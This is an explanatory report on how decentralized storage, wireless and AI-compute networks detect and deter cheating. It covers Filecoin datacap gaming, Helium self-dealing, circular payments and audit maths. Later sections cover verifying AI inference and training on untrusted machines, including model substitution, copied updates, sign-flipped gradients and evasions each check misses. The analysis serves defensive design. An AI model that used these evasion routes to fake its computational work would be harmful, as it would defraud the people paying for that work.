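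The programme responded mainly with better monitoring. In December 2022 it had released a tool that checked how clients spread their copies among providers, and by January its developers were working on a way to take datacap back. Dkkapur opposed applying strict rules to every case, arguing that useful data varies too much and that reviewers should look more closely at applications that differ from good examples. This leaves room for honest clients with unusual applications, but it makes the result depend on how careful each reviewer is.

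### Reviewing the reviewers

Later oversight therefore focused on the reviewers. Filecoin Foundation's *Fresh from FF April 2025* (2025) reports that 17 allocator organisations had completed an audit of how they handled clients' data. The foundation's undated post *How FIDL is Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Fil+* says that a steadily growing share of datacap was going to deals that followed good practice, while retrieval "remains a challenge". It gives no percentage for either.

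The reviewers had a heavy workload. Filecoin Foundation's *Fresh from FF September 2025* (2025) reports that more than 140 organisations applied to become allocators over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and 75% succeeded. This led to the distribution of over 450 pebibytes of datacap, equal to about a fifth of the network's physical storage in early 2026. Most of the applicants planned to check clients by hand.

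By December, the network scored allocators daily on measurements of their clients and providers, giving recent clients the most weight. Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) said that from January these scores would help decide who received more datacap. Allocators also had to meet minimum standards for retrieval and for their own checks on clients, and the foundation had already turned down one request for more datacap. It asked allocators to try downloading public datasets themselves and to make sure that clients were paying for storage, preferably by getting a record of the transaction. Such a record shows that a payment was made, but not that the client and the provider were different people.

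Critics thought the programme could not be fixed. *Daybreak*, which Reiers posted in early 2026 as discussion 1238 in Filecoin's official repository of improvement proposals, called for phasing out the multiplier over 12 months. Physical storage had fallen from a peak of about 17 exbibytes (an exbibyte is a little over a billion gigabytes) in mid-2022 to 2.17. Reiers wrote that a "substantial portion" of certified data might not be retrievable, citing community analyses but giving no figure. The fall in storage isn't evidence of cheating, and other participants blamed it on low token prices and expensive hardware.

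The network's totals do show how common certification had become. With the multiplier, the 2.17 exbibytes counted as 18.5, which means that about 84% of the storage was certified. A provider of certified data was therefore earning only about 17% more than the average for its disk space, and a provider without it about 88% less. One defender of the programme replied to Reiers that allocator audits took six days on average in February, and two or three for allocators with clear records. That answers the complaint that datacap was slow to obtain but says nothing about how much of it went to useless data. (A proposal called Solstice, which would replace Filecoin Plus, won acceptance in September 2026 and is waiting for a network upgrade, according to Chan (2026), in *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update*.)

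### Making a partial fake unprofitable

Penalties are easier to design when the network only has to check whether the data is there. *Shelby* (Goren, Hariri and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage network from Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto that uses random audits instead of slow sealing. The network encodes each file into different chunks of about one megabyte and assigns them to providers at random. Since no two chunks are the same, a provider can't use one copy to stand in for several.

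Providers audit each other frequently by asking for small random samples of stored data. Each provider's score is the share of audits it passed, and its storage pay is multiplied by that score. At the end of each audit period, the blockchain directly tests providers with imperfect scores and takes stake from those that fail. The number of direct tests is (1 − score²) × C, where C is a constant such as 50.

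Suppose a provider fakes a share f of its storage. Goren and colleagues calculate that this is unprofitable if

D × S > (1 − a) × w × f × T.

Here D is the chance that the direct tests catch the provider, S is the penalty, a is the chance that a chunk is audited during the period, w is the reward per chunk, and T is the number of chunks the provider has promised to store. The left side is the expected penalty and the right side the expected reward for the missing chunks. A provider that fakes a share f should score 1 − f, so it faces n = (1 − (1 − f)²) × C direct tests, and

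D ≥ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When C is 50, a provider that fakes 10% of its storage faces an average of 9.5 tests per period and has a more than 63% chance of getting caught. Over three periods, the chance rises to about 95%.

Smaller fakes are much harder to catch. A provider that fakes 1% faces only about one direct test, which has a 1% chance of hitting a missing chunk. Compared with faking 10%, the gain is a tenth as large, but the chance of detection is more than 60 times smaller. If the provider's full storage earns $1,000 per period, a penalty of about $160 is enough to deter a 10% fake, but a 1% fake requires about $1,000. The formula errs toward a higher penalty because it leaves out the effect of the score on pay. A provider with a score of 0.99 receives 99% of its full reward, which is what it would have earned by honestly promising 1% less.

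The outsourcing attack is still possible in principle, so Shelby tries to make it cost more than storage. A provider that has thrown away a chunk must read at least five others to rebuild it. Using Amazon's prices, Goren and colleagues put the cost of storing a megabyte at $0.00000077 a day and the cost of reading one at $0.00002. Fetching on demand is then the more expensive choice if the daily chance of an audit is at least

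0.00000077 / (5 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.0076,

or about one audit every 130 days. Shelby plans to audit far more often than that.

### Who audits the auditors

All of this depends on providers auditing each other honestly. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) proves that they wouldn't if nobody checked their reports. An auditor earns a small fee for each pass it reports, whether or not it looked at the evidence, so it saves money by skipping the check and reporting a pass every time. Once everyone does this, nobody needs to store anything. In the model, the only stable outcome is that every provider stores nothing, audits nothing and reports that all the others passed.

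Shelby prevents this by having the blockchain pick some of the reported passes at random and ask the auditor for the proof it received. Crystal and colleagues show that honesty then becomes the only stable outcome if three conditions hold. The reward for storage must at least cover its cost. The fee for an audit must slightly exceed its cost, to allow for honest audits that fail because of technical errors. And the penalty t for failing to produce a proof must satisfy

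t ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × r + c/(εp),

where p is the chance that the blockchain inspects a reported pass, r is the fee, c is the cost of an audit, and ε is the chance that a proof is faulty because of an innocent error. The first term is the rule that Belenkiy and colleagues used for outsourced computing. The second deters auditors who file the proofs they receive without reading them. If almost every proof is good, such an auditor rarely gets caught, so a more reliable network needs a larger penalty.

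Shelby's engineers gave rough figures in which an audit costs $0.0000001 and pays $0.0000005, and the blockchain inspects two of every 10,000 reported passes. If 1% of proofs are faulty, a penalty of about five cents is enough. The planned penalty is at least $1,000, which would be enough even if only one proof in two million were faulty. At $1,000, someone who reports a pass without having a proof gains $0.0000005 and loses $0.20 on average, 400,000 times as much.

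The proof also covers groups that collude, provided they make up less than half of all providers. Even if the members can bind themselves to a joint plan, they can save only the cost of auditing each other, which is at most the cost of one audit times the square of the group's size. For a group of 100, that limit is a tenth of a cent. The members still have to store their data, because outsiders cast most of the votes on whether they passed.

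These results rest on strong assumptions. The model treats each provider as a separate player, so Shelby needs stakes or another defence against Sybil attacks to keep one operator from controlling half the votes. The model also covers a single period and assumes that the blockchain's checks are always correct. It lets each provider store either all of its data or none, so only the simpler calculation in the design paper covers a provider who fakes 10%. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, and Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which has invested in Aptos. These ties don't affect the mathematics, but the figures that make the margins look comfortable come from the project.

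Like Filecoin's proofs, Shelby's audits can't show whether data is worth storing. But the rewards for storage and auditing come out of users' fees, so a provider who uploads junk to earn rewards has to pay for those rewards first. Because the network assigns chunks at random, most of the money would go to other providers.

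## Checking that someone wanted the service

If a network pays suppliers only when a customer pays, it doesn't have to judge whether the service is useful. This rule is vulnerable to self-dealing, in which the supplier is also the customer. None of the checks described so far would expose this, because the machine is real, is where the operator says it is, and does the work.

Self-dealing pays when the reward for a unit of use is greater than the part of the price that the customer can't get back. Suppose a network charges customers $1 for an hour of computing and rewards the supplier with $1.50 in tokens. An operator that rents its own machine makes 50 cents an hour. If the reward were 90 cents, it would lose 10 cents an hour.

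A much smaller reward is enough if most of the price returns to the operator. If the network keeps a 5-cent fee, passes the other 95 cents to the supplier and adds a 10-cent bonus, the operator spends $1 and receives $1.05. (These sums leave out the cost of running the machine, which is often small.)

### Twelve days on Helium

On 12 August 2020, Helium began charging for data on its first network, the one for small devices. Customers pay in data credits, each worth $0.00001 and enough for a message of up to 24 bytes. According to Helium's *Data Credit*, credits come only from converting HNT, Helium's token, and nobody can transfer them to another wallet. The conversion destroys the HNT, so the customer can't recover any of the price.

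The launch also changed who received 32.5% of new tokens. Helium's *Important Community Update* (2020) explains that these had gone to hotspots taking part in coverage tests. After the launch, they went only to hotspots that carried devices' data, and the full amount was distributed however little data they carried.

Suppose the pool was worth $100,000 a day, an invented figure. If hotspots carried a million packets a day, each packet would earn 10 cents, or 10,000 times what it cost to send. An operator who sent itself another nine million would spend $90 and collect $90,000. As others joined in, the reward per packet would fall, but buying one's own traffic would still pay until the total reached

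$100,000 / $0.00001 = 10 billion packets a day.

The real pool was about 1,113 HNT per half-hour reward period, according to Helium, or roughly 53,000 HNT a day. Each $1 increase in the token's price therefore let the pool cover another 5.3 billion packets a day.

HIP 6, a draft proposal from May 2020, had warned that the planned share, then 30%, was large and easy to game. It suggested raising the share to that level gradually, which would have reduced the reward for gaming without removing the incentive. Even if the hypothetical pool were a tenth of the size, self-dealing would still have been profitable up to a billion packets a day.

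After the launch, Helium reported an increase in "not useful" sensor data that was earning a large part of the pool. In an engineering post, Helium (2020) called this an "arbitrage situation" that had led users to send as much data as possible. The number of devices more than tripled and traffic rose more than tenfold. Some of the increase may have come from real customers who arrived with the launch, and Helium didn't estimate how much was self-dealing.

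Because of the surge, some real devices also had trouble joining the network, and some customers bought credits that didn't appear in their balances. Helium said the volume was less of a problem than counting it accurately, because the network counted packets off the main blockchain and had to keep several counts consistent. The company took some consolation in the fact that the surge was a stress test it could not have run in a laboratory.

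### A reward equal to the price

Helium's community approved a remedy, HIP 10, on 19 August, and it took effect five days later. Under HIP 10, a hotspot would earn HNT worth exactly as much as the credits customers had spent on the data it carried, so an operator who bought their own traffic would only get their money back. That removes the profit, but it doesn't penalise someone who has another reason to make a network look busy.

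HIP 10 moved unused data rewards to coverage rewards, so it did not reduce the total that Helium paid out. In an example in Helium's *Mining and Token Rewards*, customers spend eight million credits, worth $80, in one reward period. HNT is worth $8, so the hotspots that carried the data share 10 HNT. The other 641 HNT of the 651 HNT data pool go to coverage rewards. In this example, operators could no longer get over 98% of the pool by buying packets, but they could still exploit the coverage rewards by declaring false locations.

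A rival proposal, Helium's *Usage Based Rewards Structure*, would have paid each hotspot ten times the price of the packets it carried, counting up to 100,000 credits' worth in each reward period. It said that rewards had to be large to persuade people to build where customers needed data, and that the cap would limit "extreme" gaming. But an operator who bought data from their own hotspot up to the cap would spend $1 and receive $10 every half-hour, a profit of $432 a day. They could also add hotspots, so the cap would have needed a separate defence against Sybil attacks. About 208 hotspots at the cap would have used up the hypothetical $100,000 pool in a day.

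A hotspot that costs $400 and earns only the price of its packets has to carry 40 million of them to pay for itself, which takes about 110 years at 1,000 packets a day. A bonus large enough to shorten that time enough to matter would also give operators a reason to send packets to themselves.

### How far coverage outran demand

Two years later, Helium had a large network and hardly any paying traffic. *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network* (Schwartz, 2022) reported that devices had generated $1,151.07 in data revenue over 30 days, a figure the Helium Foundation confirmed. By the calculator in Helium's documentation, a device that sends a short message every five minutes costs about $1.05 a year. The network was therefore earning the equivalent of fees from about 13,000 such devices, while owners had bought approximately $500 million worth of hotspots.

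This is unusually good evidence of low demand. The reward equaled the price, so operators had little reason to inflate the figure, and if any of it was self-dealing, real demand was even lower.

At the time, the network issued 2.5 million HNT a month, and as much as 62% of that went to coverage when there was little data to pay for. At an illustrative price of $5 per token, coverage rewards would have been worth about $7.75 million a month, roughly 6,700 times the data revenue.

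Amir Haleem, Helium's chief executive at the time, told Schwartz that the network was in its infancy and would need hundreds of millions of devices to succeed. Frank Mong, its chief operating officer, said Helium had hundreds of clients. Most of Helium's revenue came from other fees, such as those for adding devices. Helium also charges data credits for registering a hotspot, so total spending on credits includes money from suppliers and overstates demand.

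Rawat, Daza and Signorini's 2023 study of the public ledger, *Not Enough IoT After All*, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They classified about 498 million entries made between July 2019 and September 2022. Coverage tests accounted for 95% of them and customers' applications for less than 1%. But a single entry could settle payment for many packets, so the share of entries understates how much data customers sent.

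The older network still had few customers in 2026. According to HeliumGeek, 163,607 of its hotspots received rewards on 24 June, and 114,267 of those earned them for coverage alone. The busiest 1% of hotspots that carried data received 43% of the data rewards.

### Why Helium stopped paying for coverage

Phone companies pay Helium's mobile network to carry some of their subscribers' data over its hotspots' Wi-Fi. Solana Compass reported that this traffic rose from about 24,000 gigabytes a day in June 2025 to about 91,000 a year later. At the current price of around 10 cents a gigabyte, 91,000 gigabytes a day brings in about $9,100 daily.

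HIP 149, a proposal published in June 2026, ended coverage rewards on both networks. It took effect on 29 July, though HeliumGeek dates the last coverage rewards to 6 July. In *The Next Era of the Helium Network*, Helium's new chief executive, Di Dio, wrote that proof-of-coverage paid hotspots "for existing rather than for being useful".

Helium gave three official reasons for the proposal. The first was that hotspot owners' pay no longer reflected prices. An earlier rule had aimed to pay them 50 cents a gigabyte, far more than carriers were paying. Traffic had since grown about fourfold while the number of new tokens stayed fixed and the token lost more than half its value, so owners earned much less than the target. The second reason was that coverage rewards were no longer needed. They had encouraged people to build a network before there was demand, and now diverted tokens from the hotspots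 that served users. The third was to fund growth. The proposal created about 141 million new HNT over three years to pay for international expansion, programmes for hotspot owners and the company's platform for carriers.

Fraud is not among these reasons, so the change doesn't prove that Helium had given up on detecting false hotspots. The vote is also weak evidence of what participants thought about coverage rewards. Solana Compass' *Helium opens 7 day vote on HIP 149* points out that they had to accept or reject the whole package, which included a large grant of tokens to a fund that Nova Labs administers. Even so, the change removed the reward that participants had used false locations to collect.

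### Testing the new rule

Under HIP 149, owners of mobile hotspots earn between 50% and 300% of what carriers pay. With the carrier price at 10 cents a gigabyte, the target minimum was 5 cents and the maximum was 30. If the token's price falls and earnings drop below the minimum, the network makes up the difference by reissuing tokens that were recently destroyed when carriers paid. Helium says the reissuing can take a week or two to catch up after a sharp fall in the token's price.

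An operator who could buy its own traffic would lose 5 cents per gigabyte at the minimum reward and gain 20 cents at the maximum. HIP 10 had prevented this profit by fixing the reward at 100% of the price, but HIP 149 allows up to three times as much.

Mobile hotspots could not earn amounts in the upper part of the range when the proposal passed. On 24 June, they were earning about 4 cents a gigabyte. HIP 150, a later proposal that took effect on 31 August, raised the target minimum to 80% of the carrier price, or 8 cents, for at least a year. Helium's *HIP-150* (2026) explains that Nova Labs funds this by giving up its own share of the tokens, which increases the pool for hotspots from 70% of the total to 94%. With that pool, June's 4 cents would have been about 5.4. If the token then doubled in price and traffic stayed the same, hotspots would earn nearly 11 cents, more than carriers pay.

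The main protection is therefore to control who can be a customer. Helium's *What is Rewardable Data?* says that traffic earns rewards only if one of Helium's partner carriers has authorised it. An operator can create fake hotspots more easily than it can become a national carrier. The carriers also have a reason to look for unnecessary traffic, since they pay for it.

The carrier pays Helium for the data, while subscribers usually pay the carrier a monthly fee. The person using the data may therefore pay none of the cost that is supposed to make self-dealing unprofitable. Helium limits how much of a subscriber's data can earn rewards. It also excludes speed tests and "abuse or gaming traffic", a category it doesn't define, so somebody still has to detect cheating under the new rule.

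HIP 150 also lets Nova Labs multiply rewards by up to five at busy places such as airports and stadiums. The carrier's price rises by the same factor, so the multiplier alone doesn't create a profit. Nova Labs decides which sites qualify based on what carriers want, and generating traffic isn't enough. It can withdraw a multiplier immediately for abuse. If an owner moves the equipment, its multiplier returns to one until Nova Labs approves the new location.

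The multiplier is partly an answer to a weakness of paying by the gigabyte, which gives no credit for being ready. One concert venue handled about a third of a month's rewarded data on a single night in June, but its equipment had to be there on the quiet nights too. The amount of data is also a poor measure of connection quality. Helium now offers carriers real-time quality controls along with its Wi-Fi, according to *Helium moves up market* (Fellah, 2026).

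### What a network without customers loses

If HIP 149 had applied to the older network on 24 June, seven in ten of the hotspots that received rewards would have earned nothing. In August, the council that oversees the new tokens recommended handing the older network to another company, or closing it if no suitable company came forward. Nova Labs agreed and, according to HeliumGeek, hoped to complete a handover by the end of 2026.

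Helium's claim that coverage rewards helped it overcome the cold-start problem is plausible for the mobile network, which later attracted carriers. On the older network, seven years of coverage rewards did not attract enough customers to support the equipment. Paying only for use would have saved most of the money spent on those rewards, but it might also have prevented the mobile network from getting started.

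Paying for use also makes suppliers depend on a few large customers. In late August, Nova Labs estimated that the mobile network would lose about 30% of its daily users when its current route for T-Mobile traffic ended. Hotspot owners can lose income this way even if they run their equipment honestly.

### Payments that come back

Filecoin plans to use customers' payments as evidence of demand too. Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) describes the proposal, FIP-0118, which would end Filecoin Plus and its tenfold reward for certified data. The proposal has been accepted but is not yet in force.

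Under Solstice, every provider would earn the same basic reward for the same amount of new storage, whatever the disks held, so providers would have no reason to pass off junk as a customer's data. At first, 5% of each block reward would go to "service orchestrators", companies that bring in paying customers. They would divide it according to how much each company's registered customers had paid through a system called Filecoin Pay in the previous quarter. The orchestrators' total share could rise to 50% in steps of five percentage points, but only when total payments reached a set dollar target. The network would destroy any tokens set aside for them that they had not yet earned.

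Helium destroys the tokens that a customer converts into credits, whereas a storage customer's payment goes to a supplier. If the customer and supplier are the same party, or are working together, they can keep the payment between them and lose only the fees.

Suppose, using invented figures, that orchestrators share a $1 million reward each quarter in proportion to the payments they receive, real customers pay $10 million, and fees take 1% of every payment. An orchestrator that circulates another $10 million of its own money loses $100,000 in fees but collects half the reward, or $500,000. Circular payments would remain profitable until total payments reached $100 million, the reward divided by the fee rate. A 10% fee would lower that limit to $10 million, making circular payments unprofitable because real payments already total that much, but honest customers would also have to pay the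 higher fee.

Filecoin relies mainly on approval by two groups of key-holders, who must both agree to any change in the list of orchestrators and the customers credited to them. Other participants have time to object. Anyone can recalculate the payment totals from public records, but this doesn't establish whether a payer and a supplier are unrelated.

Only one orchestrator will operate at launch, so it will have no rivals to take a share from. It could still benefit from inflated payments if they helped the total reach the next target. Filecoin's longer-term aim is to let anyone register as an orchestrator. The network would then need high fees or another way to tell real customers from accomplices.

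### Matrix products nobody ordered

The proofs of useful work built on matrix multiplication can't show that anyone else wanted the result, because they let the miner choose the matrices. In effect, the miner can order work from itself for free. Requiring a signed request for each job would not help, because the miner could sign the request too.

Pass proposes a different solution, arguing that competition drives out useless work without anyone having to detect it because rewards act as a rebate on AI computing. Suppose a multiplication costs $1.00 for a miner who needs the result and $0.77 for one who skips the useful part, a 23% saving taken from Pass's illustration. The reward for each multiplication falls as more miners join. A miner who can sell the result for $0.30 can continue until the reward drops to $0.70, but miners with useless matrices leave at $0.77. If the result sells for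 only $0.10, the useful miner has to stop at $0.90, while the others stay until $0.77.

The rebate therefore favours useful work only if the product is worth more than the 23 cents a miner saves by skipping it. The proof doesn't show what the product is worth. In the mining pool that Basu examined, the matrices appeared random, as one would expect if few of the miners had a buyer.

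## Checking AI training and inference on strangers' machines

A machine may return a wrong result even when a real customer ordered the job. Strangers' machines now do both AI training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it does better on a set of examples, and inference, which runs the finished model. Volunteer computing projects mostly checked strangers' machines by comparing their answers. This works less well for AI, because honest participants' machines can give different answers and dishonest participants can return results that look fine.

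The disagreement comes from rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. bf16, a number format common in AI, keeps fewer than three decimal digits. Different GPUs and software versions add numbers in different orders, and Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) point out in *TOPLOC* that the small differences can build up until the output changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If rounding changes a close choice between two tokens, the rest of the answer may differ too. SETI@home could accept two measurements that differed by less than a set tolerance, but there is no obvious tolerance for two paragraphs of text.

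A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, and the customer may not notice because a smaller model usually writes fluently too. The network could check the answer by running the job again itself, but Lin and Zhang (2026) note in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that this costs about as much as producing the answer.

### What a node could misreport

A paid node could lie about which model it ran, how precise its arithmetic was, how much training it did, or whose work it submitted. Lin and Zhang cite research that documented sellers of access to AI models making deceptive claims about the models, but this evidence does not come from a reward network. Lower precision and skipped training both save money, but the evidence on detecting them comes from violations that researchers staged. Organisers of live training runs say they had to design against copied work, but they don't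 show how common it was.

Most of this literature therefore describes attacks that researchers carried out on their own systems. Such tests can show whether a check catches a known attack, but not how often anyone tries it or what someone with money at stake would try instead.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In one model that Ong and colleagues tested, the last layer produces 4,096 of them for every token. A different model or prompt gives different numbers, so a record of them is evidence of what the node ran. Storing all of the last layer's activations would take about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least.

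The checker already has the finished text, so it can run the correct model over all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can be up to 100 times as fast. The checker then compares the two sets of 128 numbers. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and digits for the detail. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the exponents disagree, or if the digits differ too much in the numbers whose exponents agree.

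At most 28 of the 128 exponents disagreed when honest machines used different GPUs and software, compared with at least 125 when a node used the wrong model. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. TOPLOC also caught nodes that used 16-bit arithmetic instead of the expected 32-bit. In all these tests, it caught every dishonest run and flagged no honest ones.

Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying errors from these same comparisons, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring. But a check with no errors in 1,000 trials could have a true false-flag rate of about 0.3%, which matters on a network that handles millions of jobs.

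The paper also lists several weaknesses. The method can barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and it may miss slight changes to a model or prompt. It can't detect a node that has a small model write the answer and uses the large one only to produce the fingerprint. A customer might also search for prompts that make honest nodes fail the check.

The alternative is a general cryptographic proof of the whole calculation. Ong and colleagues report that one such system takes 986 seconds per token to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

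Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's designers work, used the method in a live run with machines that anyone could contribute. These machines generated solutions to maths and programming problems, which trusted computers used to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Making the fingerprints slowed the contributed machines by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the node that sent it lost its stake and its place in the run.

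The run needed other checks because a correct fingerprint doesn't show that a node finished the job or chose its problems fairly. Long answers cost more to generate, so a node could save money by stopping early. Validators accepted an answer only if it had reached the maximum length or the model had given ending there a probability above 10%. To stop nodes from picking easy problems, the system calculated each node's problems from its address and the current step. Validators also looked for words that the large model would have given a very low probability, a sign that a smaller model had written them. This check partly makes up for TOPLOC's inability to detect such a substitution.

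Jaghouar and colleagues describe what the checks were meant to catch but not how many cheats they caught. Their description is good evidence that such checks are practical in a live run, but not that participants were honest.

### Copied updates in open training runs

In one common form of distributed training, every participant trains a copy of the whole model on different data and publishes an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the parameters. Participants then download the best updates, average them and continue training. Since the updates are public, someone can copy one and submit it without doing any training. An operator can also register several times and upload the same update under each name.

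Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) identify both problems in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which describes an open run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. The run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds and paid participants in tokens according to how much their updates improved it. This measure alone would have rewarded copying, because a copied update improves the model as much as the original.

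Their solution was to assign each participant its own data in every round. Training on particular examples usually helps most with those examples, so an honest update should improve the model more on the assigned data than on random data, while a copied one should do so only by chance. The validator records +1 when an update passes this test and −1 when it fails, then multiplies the participant's quality rating by the running average. An honest participant that passes 80% of the time has an average of 0.6. A copier passes about half the time, so its average is close to zero and it earns little.

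The organisers also scaled every update to the same size so that no single participant could dominate the average. They say this greatly reduced the impact of "byzantine" peers in practice. The term covers broken machines and well-meant experiments as well as sabotage, so this confirms that the live run received bad updates, but not that anyone sent them on purpose. They acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could still escape detection and a harmful update could get through before the sender's score fell.

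The same group later used this approach for a much larger, 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that, on average, 24.4 participants were active at each step and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. It filtered out submissions that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. The share left out, nearly a third, does not measure cheating, because the organisers kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out.

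The finished model scored 67.1% on a standard knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model of similar size. If anyone cheated, it did not ruin the model, but it may still have reduced honest participants' pay.

### Rerunning work without warning

Another Bittensor contest paid only the winner. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged "model hoarding", presumably because participants gained nothing by sharing a good model with rivals. Hoarding is closer to optimising within the rules than to cheating, but it defeated the purpose of training together.

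IOTA, the replacement, splits one large model into stages of a few layers each. Participants process data for one stage, pass the results to the next, and earn a fixed amount for each batch they complete. A validator picks a participant at random, reruns part of its training and measures how closely the results match, allowing for small rounding differences. Participants don't know when a validator is checking them, so they can't behave well only during checks.

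The validator has to repeat all the work it checks. If validators can check 5% of participants each period, checking adds about 5% to the computing, and a participant who cheats constantly will go 20 periods on average before a validator checks them.

Rerunning the work also requires everyone to train in the prescribed way. Quinque and colleagues accept that, for now, participants can't improve the training method. Lidin and colleagues instead paid for improvement in the model, so a participant who found a better method could earn more, but the validator had no exact calculation to compare with the participant's.

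When IOTA merges participants' work, it assigns one piece of the model to every pair of participants in a stage. Both merge it, so there are two versions of each piece. In an example with 50 participants, the 10 deceptive ones stood out because they disagreed with their peers. But 45 of the 1,225 pieces, nearly 4%, would belong to two deceptive participants, who could agree on a false version. IOTA tries to prevent this by not telling participants who shares their pieces.

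The description was written just before the planned launch in June 2025. It includes preliminary experiments and simulations but no measured detection rate for the reruns.

### Monitoring the stages of a pipeline

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) checks the same kind of production line without rerunning anything. Trusted computers between the stages keep a moving average of the numbers that participants pass along and flag anyone whose numbers are too far from it on any of four measures. Five violations normally lead to a ban, but a long run of clean results cancels earlier violations.

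The researchers tested this on a model with 600 million parameters and 128 workers, about a quarter of which they programmed to misbehave. SENTINEL caught every worker that sent constant values instead of doing the calculation, but none that reversed the signs of their gradients, the numbers used to adjust earlier stages. The missed attacks did limited harm, raising the model's final error score from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Without monitoring, some other attacks pushed it above 10.

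A payer also has less reason to worry about these misses because the saboteurs had to calculate each gradient before reversing it, so they saved no work.

False flags are a bigger problem. In a test that mixed many kinds of attack, SENTINEL caught 92% of the attackers, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. On a model with 4 billion parameters, 95% of the workers it flagged were attackers, but it missed nearly a third of the attackers.

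SENTINEL did worst on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the attackers sent old results instead of new ones. It flagged every attacker, but 62.5% of the workers it flagged were honest. Flagging every worker in the attacked stages would have produced the same score, since three in eight of them were attackers.

SENTINEL also requires an honest majority in each stage and a warm-up period with only honest workers, so an open network would need a way to identify honest workers before it could start using the check.

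### Auditing a finished training run

In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a customer pays one provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The provider saves the state of the model at regular intervals, perhaps every 2,000 steps, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the record. A random draw then selects intervals for a committee to check. Each committee member repeats the training from the saved state at the start of an interval, then compares the gradient at the end with the one calculated from the provider's own saved state. If any selected interval fails, the provider loses the payment and some or all of its deposit.

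To set the limits, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how much the gradients differed. They tripled these limits for the attack tests. They check the whole range of differences because a single overall figure can hide tampering with a few parameters. Earlier "proof-of-learning" schemes could be forged partly for this reason, and in one of Su and colleagues' tests, every manipulated run passed a check based on a single overall figure.

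The researchers tried four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, lowering the precision and altering the input. OVIG caught every instance, and the differences were typically at least 700 times the limit. They also tried to push a language model towards chosen wrong answers. Without a check, this worked for 86% of the targets, but it worked for none when the manipulation had to stay within OVIG's limits. Testing the finished model would be a poor substitute, because in another experiment ten successful manipulations of an image model lowered its accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

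In the main cost example, auditing 5% of the training with a committee of five adds 14.3% to the computation and requires a deposit of about $493. Auditing 1% adds 3.1% but raises the deposit to about $2,436.

OVIG's perfect detection applies only to the intervals that the committee opens. A run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a 5% audit opens 25 of them. A provider who takes shortcuts in a tenth of the intervals has about a 93% chance of getting caught, but one who tampers with a single interval has only a 5% chance. Each manipulation of the image model took 100 training steps, which fit inside one interval. Random audits protect customers better against a provider who often takes shortcuts than against a saboteur, who may gain more from one hidden change than the deposit is worth.

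Honest providers can also fail an audit, because they have to pass on every opened interval. In the tests, honest intervals failed at most 1.1% of the time, when the limits came from a different dataset. At that rate, an honest provider with 25 opened intervals per audit would fail about a quarter of its audits, unless the committee's majority vote corrected some of the errors.

### Deterrence when honest work can fail

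The basic deterrence condition has to change when honest workers can fail an audit. Let a be the share of jobs that the network audits, d the chance that an audit detects a fake, and f the chance that it wrongly flags an honest job. As before, a job pays 1.00, honest work costs 0.60 and faking it costs 0.05. Anyone flagged loses the payment and a stake of S. An honest worker can expect to earn

0.40 − af(1 + S)

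per job, and a cheat

0.95 − ad(1 + S).

Cheating stops paying when

a(d − f)(1 + S) > 0.55.

Su and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for training. If S is 10, d is 0.9 and f is 0.02, the network has to audit about 5.7% of jobs. An honest worker then loses about 0.0125 per job to false flags, or 3% of its profit.

This loss rises with a(1 + S), the same quantity that deters cheats, so the network can't reduce it by raising the stake and auditing less. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, the loss is 0.55 × f/(d − f) whatever the stake, so the network can reduce it only by making its audits more accurate.

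Lin and Zhang make this the main result of their analysis. They suppose that honest workers will accept losing at most a share ε of their income to false flags, and that faking a job saves a share γ of the payment. An audit rate that deters cheats without driving away honest workers exists only if

f/d ≤ ε/γ.

If workers accept a loss of up to 1%, audits catch 90% of fakes, and faking saves the entire payment, the false-flag rate f can't be higher than 0.9%. In the example above, faking saves only 55% of the payment, which raises the limit to about 1.6%, still below the example's false-flag rate of 2%.

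Another proposal uses workers' own unpaid earnings as the stake. The network holds each payment for, say, seven days, and a worker caught cheating loses everything still held. A busy worker has more to lose, so the network can audit a smaller share of its jobs. With a safety margin, about 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough, whether the worker does 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

New workers have no earnings to lose, so the network audits them heavily at first, rerunning about 16 to 26 jobs before their held earnings reach the normal level. This lets honest people join without putting up a large stake. A cheat who returns under a new name faces the same heavy audits again.

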